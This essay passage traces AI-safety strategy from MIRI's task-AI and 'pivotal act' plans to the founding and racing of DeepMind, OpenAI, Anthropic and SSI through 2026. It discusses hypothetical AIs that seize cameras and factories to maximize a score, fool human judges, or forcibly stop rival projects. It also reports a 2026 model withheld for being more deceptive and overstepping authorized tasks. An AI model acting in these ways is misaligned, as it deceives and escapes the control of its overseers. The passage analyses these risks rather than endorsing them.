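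In this model, persuading an existing team does far more good than founding a third one, and persuasion works best in public. Gan's figures also favour persuasion. A fourth ordinary laboratory raises the risk from 75 to 81 per cent, whereas restraint by one of the existing three lowers it to 57 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers.

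A small team can also help without entering the race, by doing safety research. In Gan's model, laboratories race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to keep to a mutual pause, although it never rules out a race completely.

The case against entering depends most on the assumption that rivals understand the danger and skip precautions because of competition. Yudkowsky and Legg mostly worried about researchers who didn't believe in the danger. These researchers have few precautions to give up, so *d* is close to zero and a safer newcomer helps whenever it has some chance of winning. The more seriously the leading developers take safety, the more harm another competitor can do by making them hurry.

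Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If any laboratory's AI can do so, as in Gan's model, a newcomer adds some risk even when it loses. The accuracy of the newcomer's estimate of *x* matters just as much. If a team thinks its design is 80 per cent safe when the true figure is 40, its winning brings no benefit, and any precautions its rivals skip to compete with it only add to the danger.

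## 2013–2024: From an AI that shapes the whole future to one limited task

MIRI never came close to building a smarter-than-human AI, and by 2013 its leaders were divided over whether it should try. The bylaws they rewrote early that year committed it to doing research, raising awareness, advising people and, "as necessary", building such an AI with humane and stable goals. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that this wording was a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would never need to build the AI. But in an October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it."

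Muehlhauser also asked whether friendly AI research was the best use of a donor's money. If a superintelligence will eventually shape everything, he argued, people today can affect the distant future almost only by affecting how that machine turns out. He compared the machine to a probe bound for solar systems that will soon be out of reach, which people on Earth can influence only by changing what is on board. He thought the most dubious step in the argument was the claim that friendly AI research was the most promising way to influence the machine. Better forecasting or research on strategy might do more. MIRI still spent most of its budget on friendly AI research.

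### Mathematics first

In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would focus on research, after years of also running conferences and rationality training. It cut its public outreach because it doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had prestige it could not match. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called for even less outreach and more technical work.

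In its research, MIRI chose mathematical problems over philosophical ones. It called a problem philosophical if nobody could yet state it clearly, such as how to extrapolate human values. It hoped that researchers would eventually turn all of these into mathematical problems, which can be stated precisely.

One problem, the "Löbian obstacle", already had a precise statement. Suppose an AI will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version's conclusions are reliable. If both versions reason with the same mathematical system, the AI has to prove, for every statement *P*, that if the system proves *P*, then *P* is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a system can prove this for a given *P* only if it can also prove *P* itself. A system that could prove it for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An AI of this simple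 kind can fully trust only successors that use a weaker system, so its reasoning would get weaker with each rewrite. This stood in the way of the self-rewriting AI that Yudkowsky wanted.

MIRI also had practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Few people could do good research on strategy, partly because little of it was written down. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. Workshops cost only about $5,000 each. At the first, in November 2012, four participants developed a logic that uses probabilities to get around a famous limit on how far a formal language can define truth for its own sentences.

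Interest from mathematicians is weak evidence that a problem matters for safety. MIRI had chosen its problems partly because outsiders could easily start working on them, and a problem can attract good mathematicians even if work on it doesn't help anyone build a friendly AI.

### From sovereign AI to task AI

Yudkowsky had devised coherent extrapolated volition for an AI that pursues long-term aims on its own judgement. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called such an AI a sovereign. Over the next few years, MIRI came to favour a task AI, which carries out limited jobs that people give it. One participant in a 2025 discussion remembered a deliberate switch around 2016 but wasn't confident of the year. By the end of 2017, the task AI was part of MIRI's published strategy.

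Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article in an online reference work that Yudkowsky contributed to heavily, explains why the smaller aim might be easier. To cure cancer without killing the patients, an AI needs to know something about what people value, but far less than it would need to decide what the whole future should be like. It can stop when it has finished, and it can ask its users what they mean, as long as it notices that an order is ambiguous. It also needs only enough power for the job, so its makers can try to stop it from improving itself further. The article concludes that the change might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

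Small jobs can still go badly wrong. Suppose someone orders an AI to paint one car pink. If the AI gets a point for every pink car, it will never finish, so its makers give it 1 point if this car is pink and 0 otherwise. But if the AI maximizes its expected score and is 99 per cent sure the car is pink, it can still gain 0.0099 points by becoming 99.99 per cent sure. If nothing counts against the extra effort, it will take over any cameras, guards and paint factories that might help. Researchers therefore looked for "mild optimization", which would make an AI stop once it had done a job well enough.

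They also wanted the AI to avoid side effects, but a crude rule against them could backfire if the AI rearranged the whole universe to minimize its measured impact. They wanted it to interpret its orders conservatively too. If it has seen some examples of burritos and is told to make burritos, it should make only things very much like those examples.

Yudkowsky warned in *Limited AGI* that limiting an AI's power is also hard. More power helps with almost any job, so the designers would have to suppress the AI's attempts to gain it in many different places. They can't simply leave out a dangerous skill either, because an AI may be able to work it out from more general ones.

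A task AI also brings back a danger that the older plan had tried to remove, which is that the people in control of the AI might misuse it. Programmers of a sovereign would be tempted mainly while building it, since it would not take their orders afterwards, whereas the users of a task AI would have the chance to misuse it every day.

Paul Christiano doubted that asking people for instructions would make a task AI much safer. In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, he imagined a version that usually predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. If its predictions are accurate, it is as safe as an AI that always asks. If they are sometimes wrong, he expected ordinary mistakes, because an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its user would not order his own death. An AI that had to wait for people before every important decision would fall far behind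 its rivals.

Yudkowsky answered that a powerful AI searching for plans its user would approve might find one that the user mistakenly approves and that kills him. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that a sovereign was much harder to build than a cautious task AI. But he acknowledged that nearly all the difficulty might be in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case a sovereign would be only about 1 per cent harder.

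In a later discussion, another researcher argued that a sovereign might be easier than a task AI, because what an agent wants may have a short mathematical definition, while "no undesirable side effects" depends on many details of what people find undesirable. Yudkowsky replied that people do not have a tidy set of preferences for an AI to copy, and that a very intelligent AI could fool the human judges who trained it. A MIRI employee thought the deadline mattered more than which design was simpler in theory. He doubted anyone could build a good sovereign within a year or two of learning how to build AGI, and he thought a rushed sovereign that was 95 per cent right would carry a much larger risk of terrible suffering than an equally flawed task AI. In 2013, Wei Dai had raised the same worry about designs that are almost right.

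### The pivotal act

A task AI that only cures cancer would not stop the next project from building an AI that kills everyone. MIRI therefore wanted the first task to be a pivotal act, a single action that would stop others from building a dangerous AI or otherwise greatly improve humanity's chances.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a friendly superintelligence and a black ace is an unfriendly one. An action that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal, while one that raised it from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. The article defines the term strictly because researchers can connect almost any project to the survival of humanity. For example, someone studying unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries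 hostile, and hostile countries start arms races.

In one of its examples, a task AI copies the brains of 50 researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment, but they would have far more time to do it than their rivals would have to catch up.

*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future to the need for such an act:

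1. People do not yet know what the best long-run future would be, and they need a stable period in which to work it out.
2. They cannot have that period while any new AGI project might cause a catastrophe, so somebody has to end the danger first.
3. Ending it takes some new technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job.
4. Somebody therefore has to build an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of abilities needed to end the danger.
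5. This takes a trustworthy project with a large enough lead to spend time on safety, whose developers understand what each part of their system is doing.
6. To make that possible, leading researchers have to choose designs that people can understand, long before the AGI is finished.

Extrapolated volition, or something like it, could wait for the stable period. MIRI focused its own research on the last step in the list, and thought that anyone from a small start-up to an international project might build the AGI. A team with no hope of building AGI first could still help through such research if the leading developers took its advice, though those developers went on to rely on opaque neural networks.

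Yudkowsky later guessed that, even if things went well, AGI would spread beyond the first few groups between three months and two years after they had it. One of those groups would have to act before then. His usual example of such an act was using an AI to build microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He said he did not plan to do this and had a different act in mind, which he would not describe. He used the example to show how powerful the act had to be, and how unacceptable it would be in ordinary politics.

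### Does planning one make things worse?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had previously worked at MIRI, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a team could do harm merely by planning such an act. He pointed out that a team that means to shut down its competitors by hacking, sabotage or threats has to recruit people willing to do these things. Other organizations won't want to work with it. As it grows, its members will start to suspect newcomers of disloyalty. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Rivals who learn of the plan, perhaps from staff who have left, will fear for their property and even their safety, and will take more risks to finish first.

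Critch agreed that humanity might need some way to shut down a runaway AI, but he didn't want an AI company to be in charge of doing so. Long before a company had AGI, it would probably have other surprising systems that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

In the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that frightening demonstrations had not been enough before. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though its danger is easier to understand than that of AI and much less money is at stake. He accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause trouble, but thought one team was several orders of magnitude more likely to carry one out than all the major governments together. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function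 research banned first, since that should be far simpler. A year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI than his argument implied.

Even if Wentworth was right about the orders of magnitude, the plan could still do more harm than good, just as a careful newcomer can make a race more dangerous. Suppose a team has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with a pivotal act, and if it fails, the outcome depends on other people's AI. If that AI would otherwise have a 40 per cent chance of turning out well, the plan does harm on balance once the team's hostility lowers that chance by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the plan would do no harm on balance even if it reduced that chance to zero. Critch's objection should therefore worry people who are hopeful about humanity's chances much more than people who think humanity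 is almost certainly doomed.

Another commenter asked what the team would do after melting the chips. The commenter expected every government to treat the team as an enemy, and countries to rebuild the factories and resume the race with more hostility. Wei Dai made the same objection in 2025, writing that everyone would start building new chips the next day. He thought Yudkowsky's undisclosed act had similar problems.

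One reply was that melting the chips once would not count as a pivotal act, for this reason. The AI would also have to stop people from replacing them, perhaps by using machines that destroyed new chips and were very hard to eradicate, or by spreading extremely effective propaganda. The commenter expected people to design chips that the machines did not recognize. He thought any lasting solution would turn the team into a world government, and that an AI able to bring this about safely would not be much easier to build than a fully friendly one.

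The objection is serious. MIRI preferred a task AI because its job would be small and would end, but an AI that has to stop the whole world from making chips for decades has neither advantage. Copying researchers' brains avoids some of the trouble, since the copies might solve alignment before rivals could respond, but an AI that could make the copies would need a deep understanding of the brain.

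In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that no weak pivotal act exists, since anything powerful enough to stop all other AGI projects is also dangerous. Critch quoted this with approval in his sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), and concluded that no single group should attempt a pivotal act. He proposed instead that many states and companies each do part of the work. For example, they could make the internet much more secure and install devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any computer running a rogue AI.

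Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that the proposal sounded less frightening than melting chips only because it was vaguer. Those were fair questions, but nobody could ask them about the act he had in mind, because he was keeping it secret.

Some people thought the idea of a pivotal act was unhelpful. One objection in *Pivotal acts means something specific* was that the term encourages people to look for heroic actions, when people seldom make complex systems safer that way. A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested thinking of political and technical ability as substitutes. A team with more political support can manage with a weaker AI, which is easier to test and align, but any realistic plan will need some of both.

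### Six conditions for building

The 2017 strategy required an "operationally adequate" project, a term Yudkowsky explained in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and MIRI published it in 2022. A project could be "token", "improving" or "adequate" on each dimension, and he described higher levels for some of them.

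Trustworthy command comes first, and it concerns who controls the AI, both legally and in practice. A project reaches the token level if the people in control neither oppose alignment nor want an AGI in every household. An adequate grade requires everyone on the governing board to understand the danger. The board must also accept that the technical leaders may keep a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI.

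A project also needs research closure, the ability to keep its discoveries to itself. In a token project, researchers can get away with not publishing, though somebody always objects that another group will publish the same idea in six months. In an adequate one, everyone supports secrecy and people learn only what they need to know. Yudkowsky expected that outsiders who learned the main ideas could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour.

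Operational security is protection against theft. At the token level, strangers can't wander through the building. At the next level, an amateur can't steal the code. An adequate project screens its staff as governments do for secret work and runs its AI in a guarded room with no outside connection. Even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed.

The fourth condition is commitment to the common good. Yudkowsky expected that the operators of the first task AI would have to police every other use of AGI, which would give them a veto over the whole future. He therefore wanted leaders who, in the long run, were committed to something like extrapolated volition and, in the short run, would put not destroying humanity ahead of everything else that seemed like a good idea. He gave only a token grade for vague remarks about democracy and sharing the benefits.

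Yudkowsky thought the alignment mindset was the hardest to obtain. An adequate project has a technical leader who can invent deep safety measures and has the authority to impose them. Everyone on the team expects the work to be terribly difficult, and they write down the assumptions the project's safety depends on and keep checking them. People who lack this mindset usually can't recognize it in others. He said that a new project would in practice have to trust either him or Nate Soares, though he did not rule out one led by Christiano.

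The last condition is resources, which an adequate project meets by being two years ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected that for at least a year the team would be unable to use its AGI safely, while anyone with the code could remove the restraints and destroy the world. A single worldwide project with ten extra years for safety would be better still, but he called this unrealistic and advised people not to attempt it, because they would probably create a more dangerous competitor.

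No project met all six conditions, and Yudkowsky complained that there was "no good guy group in AGI". He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for adequate resources but fell short on other conditions, and that OpenAI was further behind in several ways.

A high grade on one dimension doesn't make up for a low grade on another. A project with an independent 50% chance of being adequate on each of the six dimensions would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing. Yudkowsky also argued that when two projects merge, the merged project gets the lower of their two grades. That counts against the mergers that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had recommended, since a careful team that merged with a careless one would no longer be fit to build anything.

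An outsider could check most of these conditions, such as who sits on the board or whether the server room has guards. But Yudkowsky gave no way to test for the alignment mindset without relying on his own judgement or that of a few people he trusted. If he was wrong about alignment, a project could pass for the wrong reasons, and its secrecy would make the mistake harder to find.

### Closed by default

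MIRI applied part of this test to itself. In November 2018, Soares, by then its executive director, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most new results would stay inside the organization unless staff specifically decided to release them. The results came from a programme MIRI had started the year before to pursue "deconfusion", which means getting the basic concepts of a subject clear enough that people can think about it without accidentally talking nonsense.

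Soares's reasons concerned speed as much as danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and researchers who had to explain and justify half-formed ideas to outsiders would have less time to improve them. The researchers also worried that a clearer understanding of minds might help people build more capable AI. They could think more freely if they shared ideas with colleagues first and considered the danger only when they were about to publish. A reader of *On MIRI's new research directions* thought the policy was sensible simply because concentrating on a few things is so valuable.

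Soares expected that under the policy MIRI would get less criticism from other researchers, give them less help, and have more trouble attracting and judging recruits. Donors would also have less evidence that the work deserved support. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported the decision to stop sharing most results and, in the same issue, announced a new fundraiser and asked people to join.

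In December 2020, Soares reported that this research had largely failed. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to focus on it, and MIRI was looking for another plan. Because most of the work remained private, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong, whether the team was too small, or whether someone elsewhere would have found the faults sooner. They also could not learn which approaches to avoid.

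According to a MIRI employee, some of the older mathematical programmes were still producing results in 2022, but too slowly, given how soon the leadership expected AGI. MIRI had also become less sure which plan was best and started to share more of its thinking. The employee now wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches to alignment, so that the field could move to whichever worked. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had earlier hoped for a very small group of geniuses.

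### An international halt

MIRI settled on its next plan in 2023 and published it in January 2024. The strategy update named policy, public communication and research as its aims, with research likely to get the lowest priority. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Technical work on alignment would continue in the meantime.

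Such a halt would do what MIRI had wanted a pivotal act to do: stop everyone from building a dangerous AI while people worked out what to do. It would also remove the need to build a safe AGI first. MIRI had come much closer to Critch's view that many institutions should share the job. But governments would have to answer Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about who would do the monitoring and what would happen to a country that refused.

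One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether MIRI had the right people for it, since it had probably recruited many of them for technical skill and optimism about solving alignment. MIRI had also left public outreach to others for much of the previous decade. It was now starting to build a political movement because it no longer expected to have decades left, although Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that building one takes decades.

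## 2010–2026: Companies founded to build safe AI first

While MIRI was planning to build an AGI, and then giving up on it, other people founded companies to build one. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all believed that AGI was coming and that careful people should be among the first to build it. Each company started small and had some promise or condition meant to keep it from racing recklessly. Their histories are the nearest thing to a test of MIRI's original plan, although none of them waited for a proof of safety before building.

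### DeepMind

Shane Legg warned in 2008 that the Institute was too small and too slow to build AI first. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games. They published no charter, so the best evidence of their reasoning comes from interviews. Legg told the website LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number one risk for this century" and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Hassabis described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

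Hassabis has also said that when AI systems got close to AGI, he would want to pause and bring in the world's best scientists and mathematicians to work on safety. Only a project with a long lead could do that without being overtaken.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million. The founders had asked that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. By later accounts the board met only once, in 2015. Elon Musk attended, and within months he was funding a competitor. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the founders had then spent years negotiating for more independence, which Google refused. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory so they could work faster. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

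By then DeepMind had neither a long lead nor the power to decide on a pause by itself.

### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." His email, which came out years later in a lawsuit, is close to the Institute's old argument for building. But Google, the rival he wanted to beat, owned DeepMind, whose founders had also worried about the dangers of AI.

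OpenAI's announcement that December named nine researchers and engineers, led by Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. Funders had pledged $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. As a non-profit, OpenAI would be free to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It encouraged its researchers to publish, but within weeks Sutskever told his colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI.

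OpenAI's best-known promise, made in its 2018 charter, was to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions.

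This was an unusual promise for a company, and it addresses the right problem, since two careful teams that join forces no longer pressure each other to hurry. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI. The charter also doesn't cover what happens if several rivals are equally close, or if a rival has the same clause and each company might owe the other its help.

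OpenAI has never announced that it was standing down for another developer. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week. If OpenAI was that close to AGI, at least one of the others probably was too. OpenAI could reply that it was ahead, or that none of them met its standard of care. Either reply would let it keep competing, so its promise to stand down won't do much to slow a race.

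OpenAI also changed its structure. In 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times their money. The non-profit's board kept control, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not keep him out without losing most of the staff. In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted contracts that would let his engineers leave together if the board lost its nerve. OpenAI's staff showed that such a threat can be effective, but it can also overrule a board that is acting sensibly.

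In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning superintelligence. Less than a year later the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns and became a more ordinary company, with its charitable foundation holding about a quarter of the shares.

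### Anthropic

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had studied how AI improves as developers make it larger. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Researchers would then need such systems to study those dangers, and a safety organization would have to build the systems or depend on somebody who did. Anthropic wanted to learn from experiments on real models, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted a theory first.

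Unlike Altman's argument, this one would hold even if Anthropic never finished first, because its research could make other people's AI safer. But to study the most capable systems, Anthropic has to keep up with whoever is making them, so it has to develop AI nearly as fast as if it were trying to finish first.

Anthropic was cautious at first. It trained an early version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research. After the public had seen from ChatGPT what such systems could do, Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was better than its rivals' models on most common tests. Some supporters had understood from the company's leaders that it would not push the frontier, though Anthropic had never published such a promise.

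Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 promised to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to consider delaying if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors were racing ahead.

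Kaplan's reason is serious, because a careful company that stops alone gives up its influence while the others carry on. But the founders knew in 2023 that they had competitors, and a promise to pause is only needed when there is pressure to continue. If competition is a sufficient reason to drop the promise, outsiders should not have given it much weight in the first place.

By November 2026, Anthropic was leading in AI capability. In the newsletter *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, for the hardest tasks. OpenAI's newest model equalled it on one general index of ability and was three points behind on another. The issue appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading publicly.

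### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever had helped remove Altman in 2023. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory whose only goal and product is a safe superintelligence. It planned to sell nothing until it had built one, to keep commercial pressure from affecting its work. It also planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of capabilities.

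Of the four companies, SSI is the most like the Institute, with its small, secretive team and single final product, but it started with far more money. At three months old, it had ten employees and had just raised $1 billion, as Peers noted in *What SSI's $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*. In 2000, Yudkowsky thought the Institute would be sure to reach the Singularity if it had between $100 million and $1 billion.

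According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a forecaster's study of the company, SSI raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy it that June. Gross left for Meta. In a message to staff and investors, Sutskever announced that he was now chief executive and turned away the would-be buyers (SSI, 2025). He wrote that the company had the computing power and the team it needed, and that "we know what to do."

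By November 2025 Sutskever was less committed to selling nothing. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* reports that SSI was considering a product, partly because superintelligence might take a long time. Even if SSI built superintelligence without selling a product first, he now expected to release it gradually and let it learn from being used. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his view, from the same interview, that AI had been in an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research, which would favour a small team with good ideas.

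There is a good safety argument for the change, because a team that shows nobody its work until it has built a superintelligence gets no warning from smaller failures. But the change also removes much of what made SSI different, because SSI needs customers in order to learn from them.

In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested in SSI. Neither company disclosed the amount, but later reports put it at about $5 billion. NVIDIA (2026) said that the money and its newest chips would let SSI increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that he had "research that is worthy of scaling up". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes Levy describing the strategy as one in which "a small, cracked team operates a big computer" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled).

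A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's claim that SSI would launch its first model within days. It also reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. But FutureSearch found that by 25 November, after 29 months, SSI had released no model, product or paper, though it had about 50 employees and had raised about $8 billion. The study gives a 3 per cent chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 40 per cent chance that it will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

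So far SSI has kept its promise, and it is the only one of the four companies that has kept its staff small. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its safety is ahead of its capabilities. Wei Dai had asked who would catch a secret team's mistakes. Nvidia got a rare look at SSI's research before investing, but it is hardly an independent reviewer, because it sells the chips.

### Why they could not stay small and cheap

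OpenAI's main stated reason for taking investors in 2019 was the cost of computing. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget. DeepMind's total expenses that year were about $442 million. OpenAI concluded that it would need billions of dollars, but donors had given only about $130 million of the $1 billion promised. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the summer of 2019.

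Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost multiplies by about 80 in five years. A team that could just afford to train a leading model, and then doubled its budget every year, could afford only about 40 per cent of the cost of one after five years.

| Company | Early money | Later scale |
|---|---|---|
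| DeepMind | £1.4 million from its first major investor | About $442 million spent in 2017 |
| OpenAI | About $130 million in donations | Up to $100 billion from Nvidia, under a 2025 letter of intent |
| Anthropic | $124 million in 2021 | $30 billion in a single round, February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion in September 2024 | About $8 billion in total by July 2026 |

NVIDIA (2025) described a plan to supply OpenAI with at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, containing millions of chips. This was only a letter of intent, but it indicates how much computing power OpenAI thought it needed. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI in 2028 is 0.25 gigawatts, one-fortieth as much. Sutskever has argued that such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because the big companies use most of their computers to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. He has a point, but the big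 companies also use revenue from those customers to build more data centres.

A company that depends on revenue, or on investors who expect it, no longer fully controls its release dates. Customers can switch to a better model the week it appears. OpenAI's September launch coincided with announcements from three rivals, and in mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out. A company that holds a model back for six months of safety work has to explain the lost sales to its investors and the lost lead to its staff, whom competitors are trying to hire.

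The founders had mostly foreseen this. OpenAI wrote its charter clause because it feared a late race, and SSI wanted to be free of product cycles for the same reason. But they still lacked a way to pay for computers without coming under that pressure. SSI has come closest, by raising $160 million per employee without a product, but very few people could raise money on those terms. Its example suggests that staff size matters less than the Institute assumed, and the computing budget much more.

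The companies also created some of the competition. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google's DeepMind, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start SSI. When SSI launched, one reader asked whether this was a disturbing pattern, in which an unhappy engineer leaves an AI company, starts one that claims to be safer, and adds another competitor to the race. Each founder may have been right that the previous company wasn't careful enough, but there were now four teams instead of one, and in formal race models, adding teams usually increases the danger.

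### Did the Institute inspire them?

Dai believes that the Institute's plan to build the first AGI and make it friendly contributed, through DeepMind, to today's AI companies and the race between them. He recalls warning Yudkowsky at the time that the plan would probably backfire in this way.

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky and the Institute had some influence on DeepMind and OpenAI. Legg and Hassabis went to the Institute's conference in 2010 hoping to meet Peter Thiel, an investor who helped to fund it. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced them and that Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first major investor. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind to find money when few took the subject seriously, and being critical in the decision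 to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, which may have affected what Altman said, but Altman was in a position to know how OpenAI started.

The reply is that the Institute had this effect by spreading the idea of AGI, whether or not it also planned to build one. Altman's list fits this better than it fits Dai's version, because it mentions interest, introductions and money but not anyone copying the Institute's plan. Legg had worked on AGI for years before DeepMind and thought the Institute's approach was a mistake. Someone debating Dai suggested that warnings about AI had drawn in people such as Altman and Musk, who then did destructive things because they trusted nobody else with the technology. Dai thought they wanted power and status and used distrust of Google as an excuse.

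If the plan did the damage, the Institute could have avoided it by warning people about AGI while refusing to build one, but if the idea was enough, the warnings alone would have had much the same result. The evidence favours the second version, though not by a wide margin. The two are hard to separate because the Institute taught people the premises of the case for building AGI and, for a decade, also publicly concluded that AGI should be built.

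Nobody can say how much later the race would have started without it. Google had its own large neural-network project by 2011, and in 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues showed how well such networks could recognize images. Some company would probably have aimed at AGI before long, perhaps with less interest in safety.

One defender of MIRI rejected the comparison with OpenAI. He used "racing" to mean solving alignment as fast as possible, in cooperation with anyone who can help, whereas OpenAI was trying to beat other people with methods that he thinks cannot solve alignment. His critic answered that MIRI hadn't been cooperative either, because it kept its research closed and had plans for a pivotal act. The critic also thought both organizations had gone from wanting AGI to benefit everyone to wanting to build it themselves.

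People around the Institute influenced Anthropic more directly by investing in it. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and had long funded AI safety, led its first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Dai declined a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favour.

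Tallinn discussed the decision with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares beforehand, and has called the criticism of it fair. His policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the profits on safety. He argues that well-known founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his refusal would have changed little. He also argues that his donations are most useful if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are worth most. A critic replied that the whole safety community might have refused its support, and Anthropic would then have lost recruits and goodwill as well as money. Tallinn admits that for years he couldn't easily sell such shares, so if AGI came very soon, the profits would arrive too late to spend.

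### Restraint and alarm in 2026

If careful founders make a difference, it should show in how their companies handle a model that turns out badly. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

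This decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage while its rivals were releasing models, and it is evidence that safety tests can stop a launch there. But the company withheld only one product and continued the programme. By 19 November, after a delay of weeks, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for years if one model after another failed.

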